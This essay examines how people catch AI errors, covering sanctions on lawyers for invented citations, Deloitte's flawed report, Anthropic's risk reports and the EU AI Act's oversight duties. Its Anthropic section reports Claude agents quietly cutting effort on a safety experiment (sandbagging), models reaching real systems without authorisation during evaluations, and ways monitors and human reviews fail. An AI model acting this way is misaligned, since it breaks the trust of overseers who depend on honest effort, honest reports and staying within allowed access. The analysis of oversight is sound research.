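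Lawyers can lose much more than the fine. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Judge Anna Manasco concluded that fines and public embarrassment weren't deterring lawyers. She reprimanded the three Butler Snow lawyers, removed them from the case, referred them to the state bar and ordered them to send her decision to their other clients. In *Lnu v. Blanche* in 2026, an appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

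It's hard to tell whether tougher penalties work. Manasco argued that there would be fewer cases to cite if fines were effective, but more lawyers are using AI, so the number of cases can grow even if sanctions make each lawyer more careful. Penalties can't motivate lawyers to check specifically for AI errors when they don't know that a colleague, a client or a search engine has used AI, but penalties can still motivate them to check every citation.

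Courts also use penalties to encourage people to report errors. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), an appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming. Recognising the error is usually the hard part, but in *People v. Crabill* (2023), a Colorado lawyer who discovered the false citations before a hearing didn't correct them or tell the court, and falsely blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, with all but 90 days stayed.

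Penalising lawyers less if they admit their errors is sensible because it encourages them to correct errors that nobody else has found, but it won't help if they expect never to be caught. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite invented citations because they are right about the law, and a lawyer in that position may think a quiet correction is safer.

### What firms, courts and governments changed

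Butler Snow hired an outside law firm to look for false citations in its other cases. Manasco found that Butler Snow had acted reasonably and did not sanction it. The *Ayinde* judges expected more of organisations and wrote that guidance alone was not enough. They called on the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures, and warned that courts would ask in future cases whether they had done so.

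Judge Neals put in writing his office's ban on using AI for legal research. Judge Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft, and staff must print the cases it cites and attach them. Wingate's rule seems more likely to work, because staff can't print a case that doesn't exist. It also leaves evidence that somebody did the check, and it doesn't depend on anyone suspecting an error or knowing that AI was used. Staff still have to read each case to see whether it supports the point.

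Software can do the first part of this check. Hicks describes free tools from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit, that compare citations with real court records. But a real case can still be cited in the wrong place, like the numbers in AI-written scientific papers. Deloitte's report gave the reference number of a migration case for *Amato*. A search would find that case, and only someone who opened it would see that it was a different one.

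Some courts have also changed their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a 2026 state rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. The federal appeals court that decided *Fletcher* had considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI, but decided against it. A duty to verify has the advantage of covering errors from any source, including a colleague's mistake.

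The partner responsible for the Australian report was leaving Deloitte by December 2025, and the employment department's secretary believed the firm had disciplined staff, according to Media Dragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). The finance department asked every agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year whether it had concerns about the firm's work. It was also reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

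The government has since added AI clauses to its standard documents for hiring consultants. Agencies that use the optional template in the Department of Finance's *Schedule 6* (2025) either forbid AI or approve specific uses. If an agency approves any, the consultants must name each tool and describe its purpose, how much they will use it and their safeguards. They must also check the output, keep detailed records, hand these over on request and accept full responsibility for the work.

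Under these terms, Deloitte would have had to list its use of AI on citations or break the contract. Officials reviewing the report could then have examined the citations more closely. The requirement to check the output adds less, because Deloitte's training already told staff to do that. The template lets the consultants decide who checks and what proof they keep.

Terry Flew, who co-directs a centre on AI and trust at the University of Sydney, doubts that governments can control whether people use AI to write documents. "Would you turn off spell check in Word?" he asked Graell. As AI becomes part of ordinary software, a general statement that consultants used it will apply to almost every report, so it won't help anyone decide what to check. Knowing that AI was involved also doesn't always make reviewers stricter, as the Greek teachers' reluctance to change a harsh AI grade suggests.

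A more useful disclosure would identify the parts of the text that AI changed and who checked each one against its source. Deloitte's reference list could have had two extra columns, for the name of the person who opened each source and the date they opened it. Those columns would have been blank for the invented book attributed to Crawford, unless someone had filled them in without checking.

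## Anthropic's reliance on its staff to notice failing models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is one of the few organisations that write down how far they depend on employees to notice AI errors. It does so in its risk reports, where it assesses whether its AI could contribute to a catastrophe. Its staff use Claude to write code, run experiments and study AI safety. They know much more about how AI fails than most consultants or lawyers do, so relying on staff to notice errors ought to work better at Anthropic than almost anywhere else.

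### Staff reports as a safeguard

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time. One of the dangers it covers is sabotage, in which a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The first safeguard it lists is what Anthropic calls informal monitoring, in which employees routinely report surprising or worrying behaviour through a thumbs-down button or an internal feedback channel. Staff usually use a new model for several days or weeks before it becomes the default, and they are especially inclined to report problems in the first few days.

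The other safeguards include software that monitors a sample of Claude's actions, limits on what some AI agents can access, and human review of code before it enters shared codebases. Anthropic doesn't think any of these gives very strong assurance alone, but it argues that together they would probably expose a model that attempted sabotage many times.

The argument depends on bad actions being repeated. If each one has a 10% chance of being noticed, independently of the others, a single bad action goes unnoticed 90% of the time, but the chance that 30 all go unnoticed is only about 4%. In practice the chances aren't independent, because staff who overlook a kind of behaviour once tend to overlook it again, so the real chance of missing all 30 is higher.

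Anthropic doesn't know how likely its staff are to notice and report a problem. It says it put "only modest effort" into evaluating the reliability of their reports, and that it isn't confident they would cover every important kind of bad behaviour. This matters because the company treats a lack of reports as evidence of safety. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a particular fault. If nobody reports it, that chance falls to about 1% if staff would report the fault 90% of the time, but only to about 7% if they would report it 30% of the time.

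Anthropic tested its monitoring software more thoroughly than it tested its staff. In the largest of several small tests, the software detected 91% of 187 artificial cases of subtle misbehaviour. The company could test its engineers with planted errors in the same way.

The 91% covers only the first stage of the monitoring. In February the software raised about 10,000 flags a week. Other software removed common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did). Anthropic had not tested the process from start to finish.

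### Approving commands out of habit

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, usually asks the user before it runs a command that isn't on the user's approved list. Anthropic writes that this review appears to be weak, probably because users become less cautious when the vast majority of commands turn out to be harmless. Most users also let the tool change code and run simple commands without asking. Anthropic adds that its employees still often skim or read what Claude produces.

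People tend to miss rare errors even when looking for them, but users may also have decided that reading every command isn't worth the time. An engineer who gets 200 requests a day and spends 20 seconds on each uses more than an hour a day, and may not see a harmful command all year. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a worker in this position would delegate without checking.

Engineers can click "approve" without reading the request, which makes it look as though someone has checked it. Automatic approval at least avoids that false impression. An employer could instead ask for approval only when a command could do serious damage. Staff would then have the time, and more reason, to read each request.

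Careless approval matters less if somebody reviews the code later. In February, people reviewed most of the important code used to develop models, though less of the code used in research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that by August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production codebases. In *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz infers from the company's next report that people no longer do most of the code reviews either. If he is right, the company now relies much less on both human checks.

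### What engineers hand over

Anthropic surveyed its engineers and researchers in 2025 about how they use Claude. The most common use was debugging, at 55%, according to Interview Query's *Inside Anthropic*. Engineers can quickly check whether a fix has removed a bug, although the fix can cause a new fault elsewhere. Engineers also reported more output and more freedom to work across parts of a system.

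That freedom makes errors harder to recognise, because an engineer who usually builds databases may not notice a mistake in a web page's code. Some engineers also feared that their skills were fading. As with the Polish endoscopists, relying on the tool may make people less able to check it.

Anthropic's larger study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked at about 400,000 Claude Code sessions among users in general. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. People with more expertise in the subject got more work out of Claude per instruction, and their sessions succeeded more often. Experts may give better instructions, notice more errors or both. People who mostly decide on goals can easily see whether Claude has reached them, but have to make an effort to find out how.

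### Sixteen employees and one important judgement

Anthropic also asks its staff to judge what a model can do. Its February report considers the risk that AI could automate research, including AI research, and speed it up dangerously. Opus 4.6 had scored so well on most of the company's automated tests that the tests could no longer rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

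According to Anthropic, none of the 16 staff believed that Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting tools. They thought it couldn't manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguities, and that it didn't understand the organisation's priorities well enough. Their estimates of how much it raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Some of that range may reflect differences in their jobs, but it also suggests a good deal of guesswork.

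The evaluator METR agreed in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. One significant problem was that the lowest answer available in the survey was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic would have had little basis for calling the risk very low.

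Five of the 16 had first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that some had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, while others had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question as Anthropic had meant it. METR had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up only the worrying answers is a problem even without pressure, because anyone who misunderstood the question and answered "unlikely" was never asked again.

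METR also doubted that staff can judge such questions accurately, citing its own trial in which developers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. It treated the survey's wording and small size as minor issues. One heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see", which could have encouraged low answers. Even 16 clear and unanimous answers would be consistent with up to 17% of similar staff disagreeing.

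METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating research. It recommended a larger survey with more neutral wording and an option such as "<1%". Anthropic could veto publication of the review, which is a reason for some caution about METR's independence, although METR reports that the company removed nothing.

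By August the company also had a test based on its own past work. According to Mowshowitz, it gives models problems that Anthropic has already solved and counts how often they find the underlying cause. The company's strongest internal model, which it calls Model 2, found the cause in 62.8% of cases. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could replace its research staff. The test is more like Epoch's than like an opinion survey, because Anthropic already knows the right answers.

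### The argument from researchers' scepticism

In its next risk report, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (those that act in ways their developer would find clearly objectionable) from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

The August report also relies on researchers to notice sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. A model that sandbagged on safety research could delay work meant to keep later models under control. In February, Anthropic had rated monitoring as only a weak protection against sandbagging. It was more reassured by its finding that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have a motive, and somewhat reassured that people took part in all critical research. Given that involvement, it thought sandbagging was unlikely to make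 any one experiment take more than four times as long.

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for people who use AI agents, summarises the August version of the argument: moderate delays would do no critical harm, severe delays would be obvious at the level of a whole project, and researchers remain closely involved and sceptical enough of what models produce.

The first of these claims is doubtful if only safety research slows down. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the company was producing training tasks faster than its systems could vet them. A moderate delay in vetting would have made that problem worse, even though no single project would have looked badly late.

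To notice a severe delay, staff need some idea of how long the work should take. They often have that for familiar work, but not for a new kind of experiment that only AI agents have run. A manager may then assume that the experiment is just difficult.

Scepticism should work best on false results. A researcher who doubts a surprising finding can repeat the experiment, and a false finding usually won't replicate, whether the model made an honest mistake or produced it deliberately. But researchers can't repeat an experiment that an agent chose not to try, and its absence is hard to spot.

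### Three days before someone read the notes

One incident in the August report tests this argument quite directly. Several Claude agents shared a notebook while working on a controlled safety experiment about training data that makes models misbehave. Researchers mostly followed their progress through automatic scores, summaries and the data the agents produced.

In its written reasoning, one agent raised a concern that the task amounted to helping harmful data escape detection. It accepted that the research was legitimate but stopped looking for new methods and only refined existing ones. It recorded this decision in the notebook, and other agents then did the same. The scores still looked normal. Three days later, somebody noticed that progress was slower than expected and found the explanation in the notebook.

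The incident partly supports Anthropic. A person noticed that the project was delayed, as its argument implies, and three days is not long for a research project. In February the company also predicted that some person would probably come across harmful information if it spread among many agents over a few days. Here it spread among only a few agents, and a person still found it.

Scepticism about the agents' output played no visible part in the discovery. Nothing was wrong with the data they submitted, and the scores measured only what they had done. The investigation was easy because the agents had explained themselves in plain language. If they had reduced their effort without writing down why, the researcher would have known only that the work was going slowly.

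Mowshowitz sees the delay as a failure of process, and perhaps also of trust. He doubts that Anthropic should want Claude to follow such instructions readily, and argues that a model that is going to refuse should be free to do so openly. This would also help reviewers, who could see a refusal on the first day instead of having to infer it from slow progress. He expects staff to catch deliberate sandbagging over time, but is less confident that they would notice a model that tries less hard at some tasks. He believes this already happens to some extent, although he doesn't think the effects are serious yet.

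### Evaluation runs that nobody was watching

The more serious incidents happened in cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well a model can break into practice systems. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to other organisations. An outside partner had built the evaluations. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

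Anthropic started looking for incidents after OpenAI disclosed one of its own in July, not because its staff had noticed anything odd in the results. Anthropic explains in a later assessment that it searched about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed. This set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

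The following month, Anthropic wrote in its risk report on Opus 4.6 that neither its software nor its employees had found any actions in real use that would contribute significantly to its sabotage scenarios. The later discovery doesn't make this statement false, because the statement concerned what they had found in ordinary use. But the discovery shows how little such a statement can establish about places where nobody has looked. METR (2026) had similarly written, in a review of the sabotage case, that it would have been less confident without weeks of public use of Opus 4.6 that produced no major incidents.

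Mowshowitz makes the same objection to the August report, in which Anthropic expects that it would notice seriously misbehaving models. He points out that the company didn't notice the evaluation incidents until it went back to search for them in the review prompted by OpenAI, and asks, "are you sure you would notice?" He writes that the models had open internet access 141,006 times, while Anthropic says only that they could have had it in roughly that many runs. His objection doesn't depend on this difference.

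More careful reading by staff would have been a poor remedy. The first three incidents involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500 transcripts if each run has one transcript. Someone reading 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of opening any of the six. For a 95% chance, staff would have had to read about 55,000, and the runs that went wrong each contained roughly 10 to 34 hours of work. Software therefore has to do most of the searching, with people deciding what it searches.

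The first search failed at that second task because it didn't cover all the relevant transcripts. Anthropic then widened it to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Simple software checks picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is much better evidence than a lack of complaints from staff, although any blind spot in the Claude model reviewing the transcripts could have affected the result.

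### Poor work and unauthorised actions

Staff notice poor work largely because it causes them trouble, such as a program that crashes, a chart that looks wrong or an experiment that gives an absurd result. Deliberately bad work can cause the same trouble, so a researcher who expects models to make mistakes has some protection against sabotage too. But a model that behaves badly on purpose might do so only where the result looks ordinary, and experience with its honest mistakes would then be little help in detecting it.

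An agent can also do a task well and do something unauthorised along the way, which is closer to what happened in the evaluations. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, and describes them as reckless in pursuing it. Someone who judged such a run by the model's progress could have been pleased with it.

The incidents that staff discovered through everyday work had visible effects:

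| Incident | What led staff to it |
|---|---|
| Agents reduced their effort on a safety experiment | Slow progress, then the shared notes |
| An unmonitored agent deleted other computing jobs, apparently by accident | The deletions |
| Models trained on transcripts that the company had meant to exclude | Worrying behaviour in a recent model |
| Three evaluation incidents | A disclosure by another company |
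| A fourth evaluation incident | Collecting records for an outside investigator |

In the third case, several generations of models had passed before anyone found the mistake. So even when people notice the effects of a failure, the damage may already be well advanced.

After staff find an unauthorised action, they still have to decide whether it was an honest mistake. Anthropic got this partly wrong at first. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. After further tests, it concluded that the reasoning was biased and had discounted considerable evidence that the systems were real. It now writes, "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". The investigators had relied on the model's own explanation, much as some of the BCG consultants had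 when they asked GPT-4 to defend its recommendation.

Anthropic later tested the explanation by rerunning models from points in the transcripts with different evidence. For Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An engineer who notices something odd during normal work can't run an experiment like this, so it is unreasonable to expect staff to distinguish mistakes from misbehaviour in their reports. They can usefully report what happened and leave the explanation to someone with more time.

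Even when staff report a failure, Anthropic may not investigate it. In February, the company wrote that it was less likely to investigate rare failures with no clear path to catastrophe, and that it had not evaluated how well its investigations detect misaligned models. It expected them to catch blatant cases but perhaps not subtle ones. An employee who reports several small oddities and hears nothing back may stop reporting them.

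### More monitoring, and more flags to judge

After the July disclosure, Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations and added software that blocks suspicious actions as they happen, ends the task and alerts a person. It extended automated monitoring to most other internal use of AI agents. It also asked outside evaluators to check before each evaluation that their test environments are isolated, and to monitor the runs. The company admits that its earlier monitoring missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

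These changes rely less on staff noticing problems unprompted, which is sensible when nobody reads most of the output. Anthropic reports that its new blocking software reliably catches the kinds of behaviour seen in the incidents. A separate type of monitor that examines transcripts afterwards would have caught two of the first three incidents but missed the most serious one. But the company built these systems after learning what had gone wrong, so they should do better on these incidents than on new ones. Anthropic had not foreseen the incidents from its tests before release.

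More monitoring also produces more flags, and people still have to decide which ones are real. Anthropic's software checks the tasks used to train its models and flags those that reward cheating or don't work properly. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed valid flags as false alarms, and the flawed tasks stayed in use for longer than they should have. The company is making flags harder to dismiss and trying to make them more accurate.

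The second change may matter more, because reviewers who have seen hundreds of false alarms are in much the same position as engineers who approve harmless commands all day. A stricter rule for dismissing flags gives them more work without making the next flag any more likely to be real. According to Mowshowitz, the second-stage filter in the monitoring described in August cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two of the company's tests it also removed most of the genuine detections. People then read about 50 cases a week in detail.

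Mowshowitz wants monitors to flag anything they can't explain and to check a small random share of everything, however harmless it seems. He criticises many of Anthropic's arguments but considers the report moderately good news, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected the company to disclose them all. Companies that publish less may have had similar failures, so Anthropic's list isn't evidence that its staff are unusually inattentive.

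Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. It had much less access for the staff survey, when it received only summaries of the follow-up conversations. Investigators who can choose what to read may find problems that the company didn't think to look for.

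The commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends reading random samples of raw output instead of the model's own summaries, and regularly planting known violations to see whether the monitors respond. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports another lapse, in which filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. A later review found no misuse that had given anyone practical help. The filters raised no alarms during those eleven months, but staff would also have seen no alarms if the filters had been working and nobody had asked anything dangerous. A harmless weekly test message, written to set off the filters and sent through the contractors' system, would have exposed the fault in the first week.

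## The EU AI Act's demand that overseers know a system's limits

Anthropic chose for itself how far to rely on staff to notice AI errors. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes that reliance a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems. It requires people to oversee these systems and requires companies to enable those people to know where a system goes wrong.

High-risk systems include those that select job applicants, score people's credit or mark exams, as well as some AI in products such as medical devices. The European Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). A consultancy's chatbot for drafting reports normally isn't high-risk, so the oversight rules wouldn't have applied in the case of Deloitte's invented citations even if the client had been European.

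### Who owes what to whom

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells a hiring tool to a supermarket chain, the company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The recruiter who checks the tool's recommendations for the chain is both the overseer and the reviewer.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must also supply it in a way that enables overseers to understand its relevant capacities and limitations and to "remain aware" of automation bias. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

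Article 14 only requires the provider to "enable" awareness. It doesn't require anyone to show that a particular overseer is aware of anything, or that awareness changes what they do. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and as far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, no earlier EU law explicitly named one.

Article 14 is much more concrete about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, even if neither suspects an error. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

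Article 13 is the part of the law that gives an overseer specific information about a system, because it covers what the provider must tell the deployer. The instructions for use must state how accurate the system was in testing, what accuracy the deployer can expect, and which known circumstances may affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also state how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

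The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a serious enough risk, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the regulator.

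| Article | Who has the duty | Who benefits | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Their staff, and others who use AI on their behalf | Take measures to support AI literacy |
| 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer | Explain its accuracy, limits and oversight measures |
| 14 | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer and its overseers | Make effective oversight possible |
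| 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | People affected by the system | Appoint capable overseers, monitor the system and report problems |

None of these articles puts a duty on the overseer personally. That seems fair, since a recruiter can't choose the tool or the workload.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's duties don't match the causes of automation bias. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer, which controls conditions such as workload and how accountable staff are for their decisions. A software company can display a warning about over-reliance, but it can't stop a supermarket chain from giving one recruiter 300 applications a day. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring training and support, though it doesn't mention automation bias.

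They also point out that a provider worried about Article 14 might design its system to present its outputs as uncertain, so that overseers are more likely to reject them. The deployer and the people it makes decisions about would lose the benefit of good recommendations that overseers rejected.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

According to the law firm Cooley, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It rewrote Article 4 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, but did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 26.

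Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. It now requires them to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". Providers and deployers don't have to guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual, but they still have to take account of what staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

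The lawmakers explain in the preamble that strict obligations didn't suit every kind of organisation and were a burden on smaller ones. In practice the change may be smaller than it looks, because the European Commission had already written, in its answers to questions about the old version, that Article 4 didn't oblige employers to measure what employees know about AI. Under either version, an employer could run a course without finding out whether anyone had learned anything. But under the old wording, a regulator could have argued that staff who still knew nothing after the course did not have a "sufficient" level of literacy, which is much harder to argue now.

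Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025, but the duties for high-risk systems have not started yet:

| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already regulates | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The lawmakers blamed the delay on technical standards and national authorities that weren't ready.

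The high-risk rules will apply to a hiring tool already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The preamble extends this exemption to further copies of the same type and model, so a company could buy such a tool in 2029 without taking on the duties in Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Suppliers update AI tools often, so many may not keep the exemption for long, but that depends on which updates regulators treat as significant.

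### An employer with a hiring tool

Suppose that in 2028 the supermarket chain buys a newly launched tool that assesses applications for store manager jobs. In its tests, the provider found that the tool correctly assessed 95% of applicants who had qualified in the country and 80% of those who had qualified abroad. Article 13 requires the provider to disclose known weaknesses like this one.

The disclosure helps recruiters decide which applications to check. If 800 of 1,000 applicants qualified in the country and 200 abroad, the chain can expect 40 wrong assessments in each group. A recruiter with time to check 200 applications would cover about 16 of the 80 errors by choosing at random, but about 40 by checking everyone who qualified abroad. Knowing only the average accuracy, 92%, would not have helped the recruiter choose.

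The chain must then appoint an overseer. Under Article 26, this should be a recruiter who can judge an application, has had training, and is allowed to shortlist someone the tool rated poorly. The article also requires that the overseer have "support", which presumably includes enough time to read the applications. The chain also has to tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. If it uses a high-risk tool on its existing staff, for example to decide promotions, it has to inform them and their representatives beforehand.

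A contributor to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, helps deployers prepare for the Act and writes that they will need evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system. But neither a training certificate nor a log of how often this recruiter changed an assessment would show that the recruiter can spot the tool's errors.

The chain could get a better record by testing the recruiter with planted errors. It could take 100 old applications, so that no current applicant is at risk, and alter the tool's assessment in 40 of them. For instance, it could mark an applicant as lacking a food safety certificate that appears on the second page of the CV. If the recruiter corrects 30 of the 40 and wrongly changes 3 of the other 60, the catch rate is 75% (95% confidence interval about 60% to 86%) and the recruiter accepts 95% of the correct assessments. The chain should record the date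 and the version of the tool, because an update could make the result obsolete.

Articles 14 and 26 don't expressly require such a test, and it would cover only errors that somebody can confirm from the file. It is much harder to test whether the recruiter would notice the tool underrating a talented applicant, because nobody finds out how rejected applicants would have done the job.

### Recruiters warned that an AI might discriminate

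The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, has tested whether overseers prevent discrimination when they know an AI may cause it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. These applicants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game that showed how much of a loan they would pay back. The researchers then trained AI models on the results to predict how applicants would perform. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality. The "generic" ones took both into account, and favoured men strongly and Germans less so.

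Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, either alone or with advice from one kind of AI. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also showed these professionals how the AI had graded each characteristic, so a recruiter could see that it had marked someone down for being a woman.

The professionals were no less likely to follow the generic AI than the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. Yet they didn't follow either AI closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

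This result is discouraging for a law that relies on awareness. The professionals had a warning and could see the problem on the screen, so suspecting and checking took almost no effort, but the AI's bias still affected their choices. They may not have been careless. Their pay depended on how well the chosen applicant performed, and most would have earned more by always following either AI, so someone could have noticed the discrimination and accepted it for the money. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A real overseer with hiring targets may do the same.

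The experiment can't show how much the warning helped, because nobody used the generic AI without one. Choosing people to add up numbers is also very different from choosing a store manager.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals were less prone to automation bias than to its opposite, a reluctance to follow algorithms. The professionals overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. Article 14 mentions only the danger of relying on AI too much, but a recruiter who learns only to distrust the tool might replace a fair recommendation with a prejudiced one.

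In EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre recommends clear guidelines on when to override an AI, which participants had asked for. It also recommends monitoring the results of AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. An employer would learn more from these measures than from a general reminder about automation bias, because they involve looking at what overseers do.

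### Training without a catch rate

Critics object that the Act requires capable overseers without saying how many errors they should catch. An employer could train its recruiters, record that they know about automation bias, and still let most of the tool's errors through. Economists raised a version of this objection before the EU adopted the Act. Johannes Walter of the German research institute ZEW recommended in *Human Oversight of AI Done Right* that the law recognise that human oversight can fail and include empirical tests of that oversight.

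*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether an organisation complies. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has learned about the tendency to trust AI too much and whether the system has a stop button. Or researchers could watch overseers at work for a set time and measure whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly. The checklist is cheap, but an organisation could pass it even if its overseers catch no bad outputs. The test measures whether oversight works, but it needs specialists, and someone has to decide whether to repeat it after every software update or change of staff.

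Defenders of the Act usually argue that no single catch rate would suit every use. Langer and colleagues note that overseeing a self-driving car requires long periods of alertness, while overseeing a hiring tool may require training in ethical reasoning. Some outputs have no agreed right answer, since definitions of fairness can conflict. A fixed rate would also be easy to game, because an overseer could meet it by rejecting every output.

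This is a good argument against writing a number such as 90% into the law, but a much weaker one against requiring organisations to measure their overseers' performance. A regulator could let the supermarket chain set its own target, as long as it tested its recruiters on errors with clear answers and reported what share of those errors they caught and what share of correct assessments they accepted. Small firms would struggle to pay for this, but a provider could prepare one set of test cases for all its customers.

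A vague standard also leaves employers unable to tell whether they comply. Conversely, Langer and colleagues warn that almost any arrangement could count as compliant if an organisation can justify it afterwards as the best possible. They suggest combining the two methods, using a test where the checklist is inconclusive.

Enforcing the awareness duty will be difficult for similar reasons. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision can't prove automation bias, and that for many decisions nobody can tell what an unbiased overseer would have decided. They want regulators to read Article 14 as requiring measures that reduce the bias, because they see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to display a notice.

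### The draft standard on oversight

Technical standards could settle some of this. Following a European standard is voluntary, but if the Commission formally recognises one, regulators presume that providers who follow it comply with the parts of the law it covers.

The standard on human oversight is still a draft. In December 2025, the Spanish AI regulator AESIA (2025) referred to a planned standard that covered oversight together with logging and transparency. Oversight now has its own document, part 3 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which the German standards body DIN published in August 2026. DIN gives 7 October as the deadline for public comments.

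The draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. The testing clause is a promising addition, because Article 14 mentions only awareness. But the contents list shows both clauses on a single page with the start of the next topic, which leaves little room for a detailed method or for thresholds suited to different uses. Other clauses cover overload, training material and reviewing who has been assigned to oversight, all of which depend at least partly on the deployer.

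### When a human review counts

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts organisations from making decisions that significantly affect people solely by automated means. Employers that use AI to reject applicants might hope to avoid this restriction by having a person approve each decision, and they can find out before December 2027 whether that review is good enough under the GDPR.

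The EU's data protection authorities don't accept a token review under the joint guidelines they revised in 2018. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, regulators require the reviewer to be able to overturn the decision and to know enough to take all the relevant data into account. If someone routinely applies the automated result without any real influence on it, the guidelines treat the decision as solely automated.

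This resembles Article 26 of the AI Act, which also requires competence and authority. But the guidelines focus on what the reviewer does in each case, while Article 26 is mostly about whom the deployer appoints. A well-trained recruiter who approves 300 rejections an hour might meet the Act's competence and training requirements, but could hardly consider all the relevant data. The guidelines therefore come closer to requiring an actual check. They don't set a catch rate either. An employer can't prove that its reviews are meaningful just by showing that recruiters sometimes overrule the tool.

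### Overseers who no longer do the work

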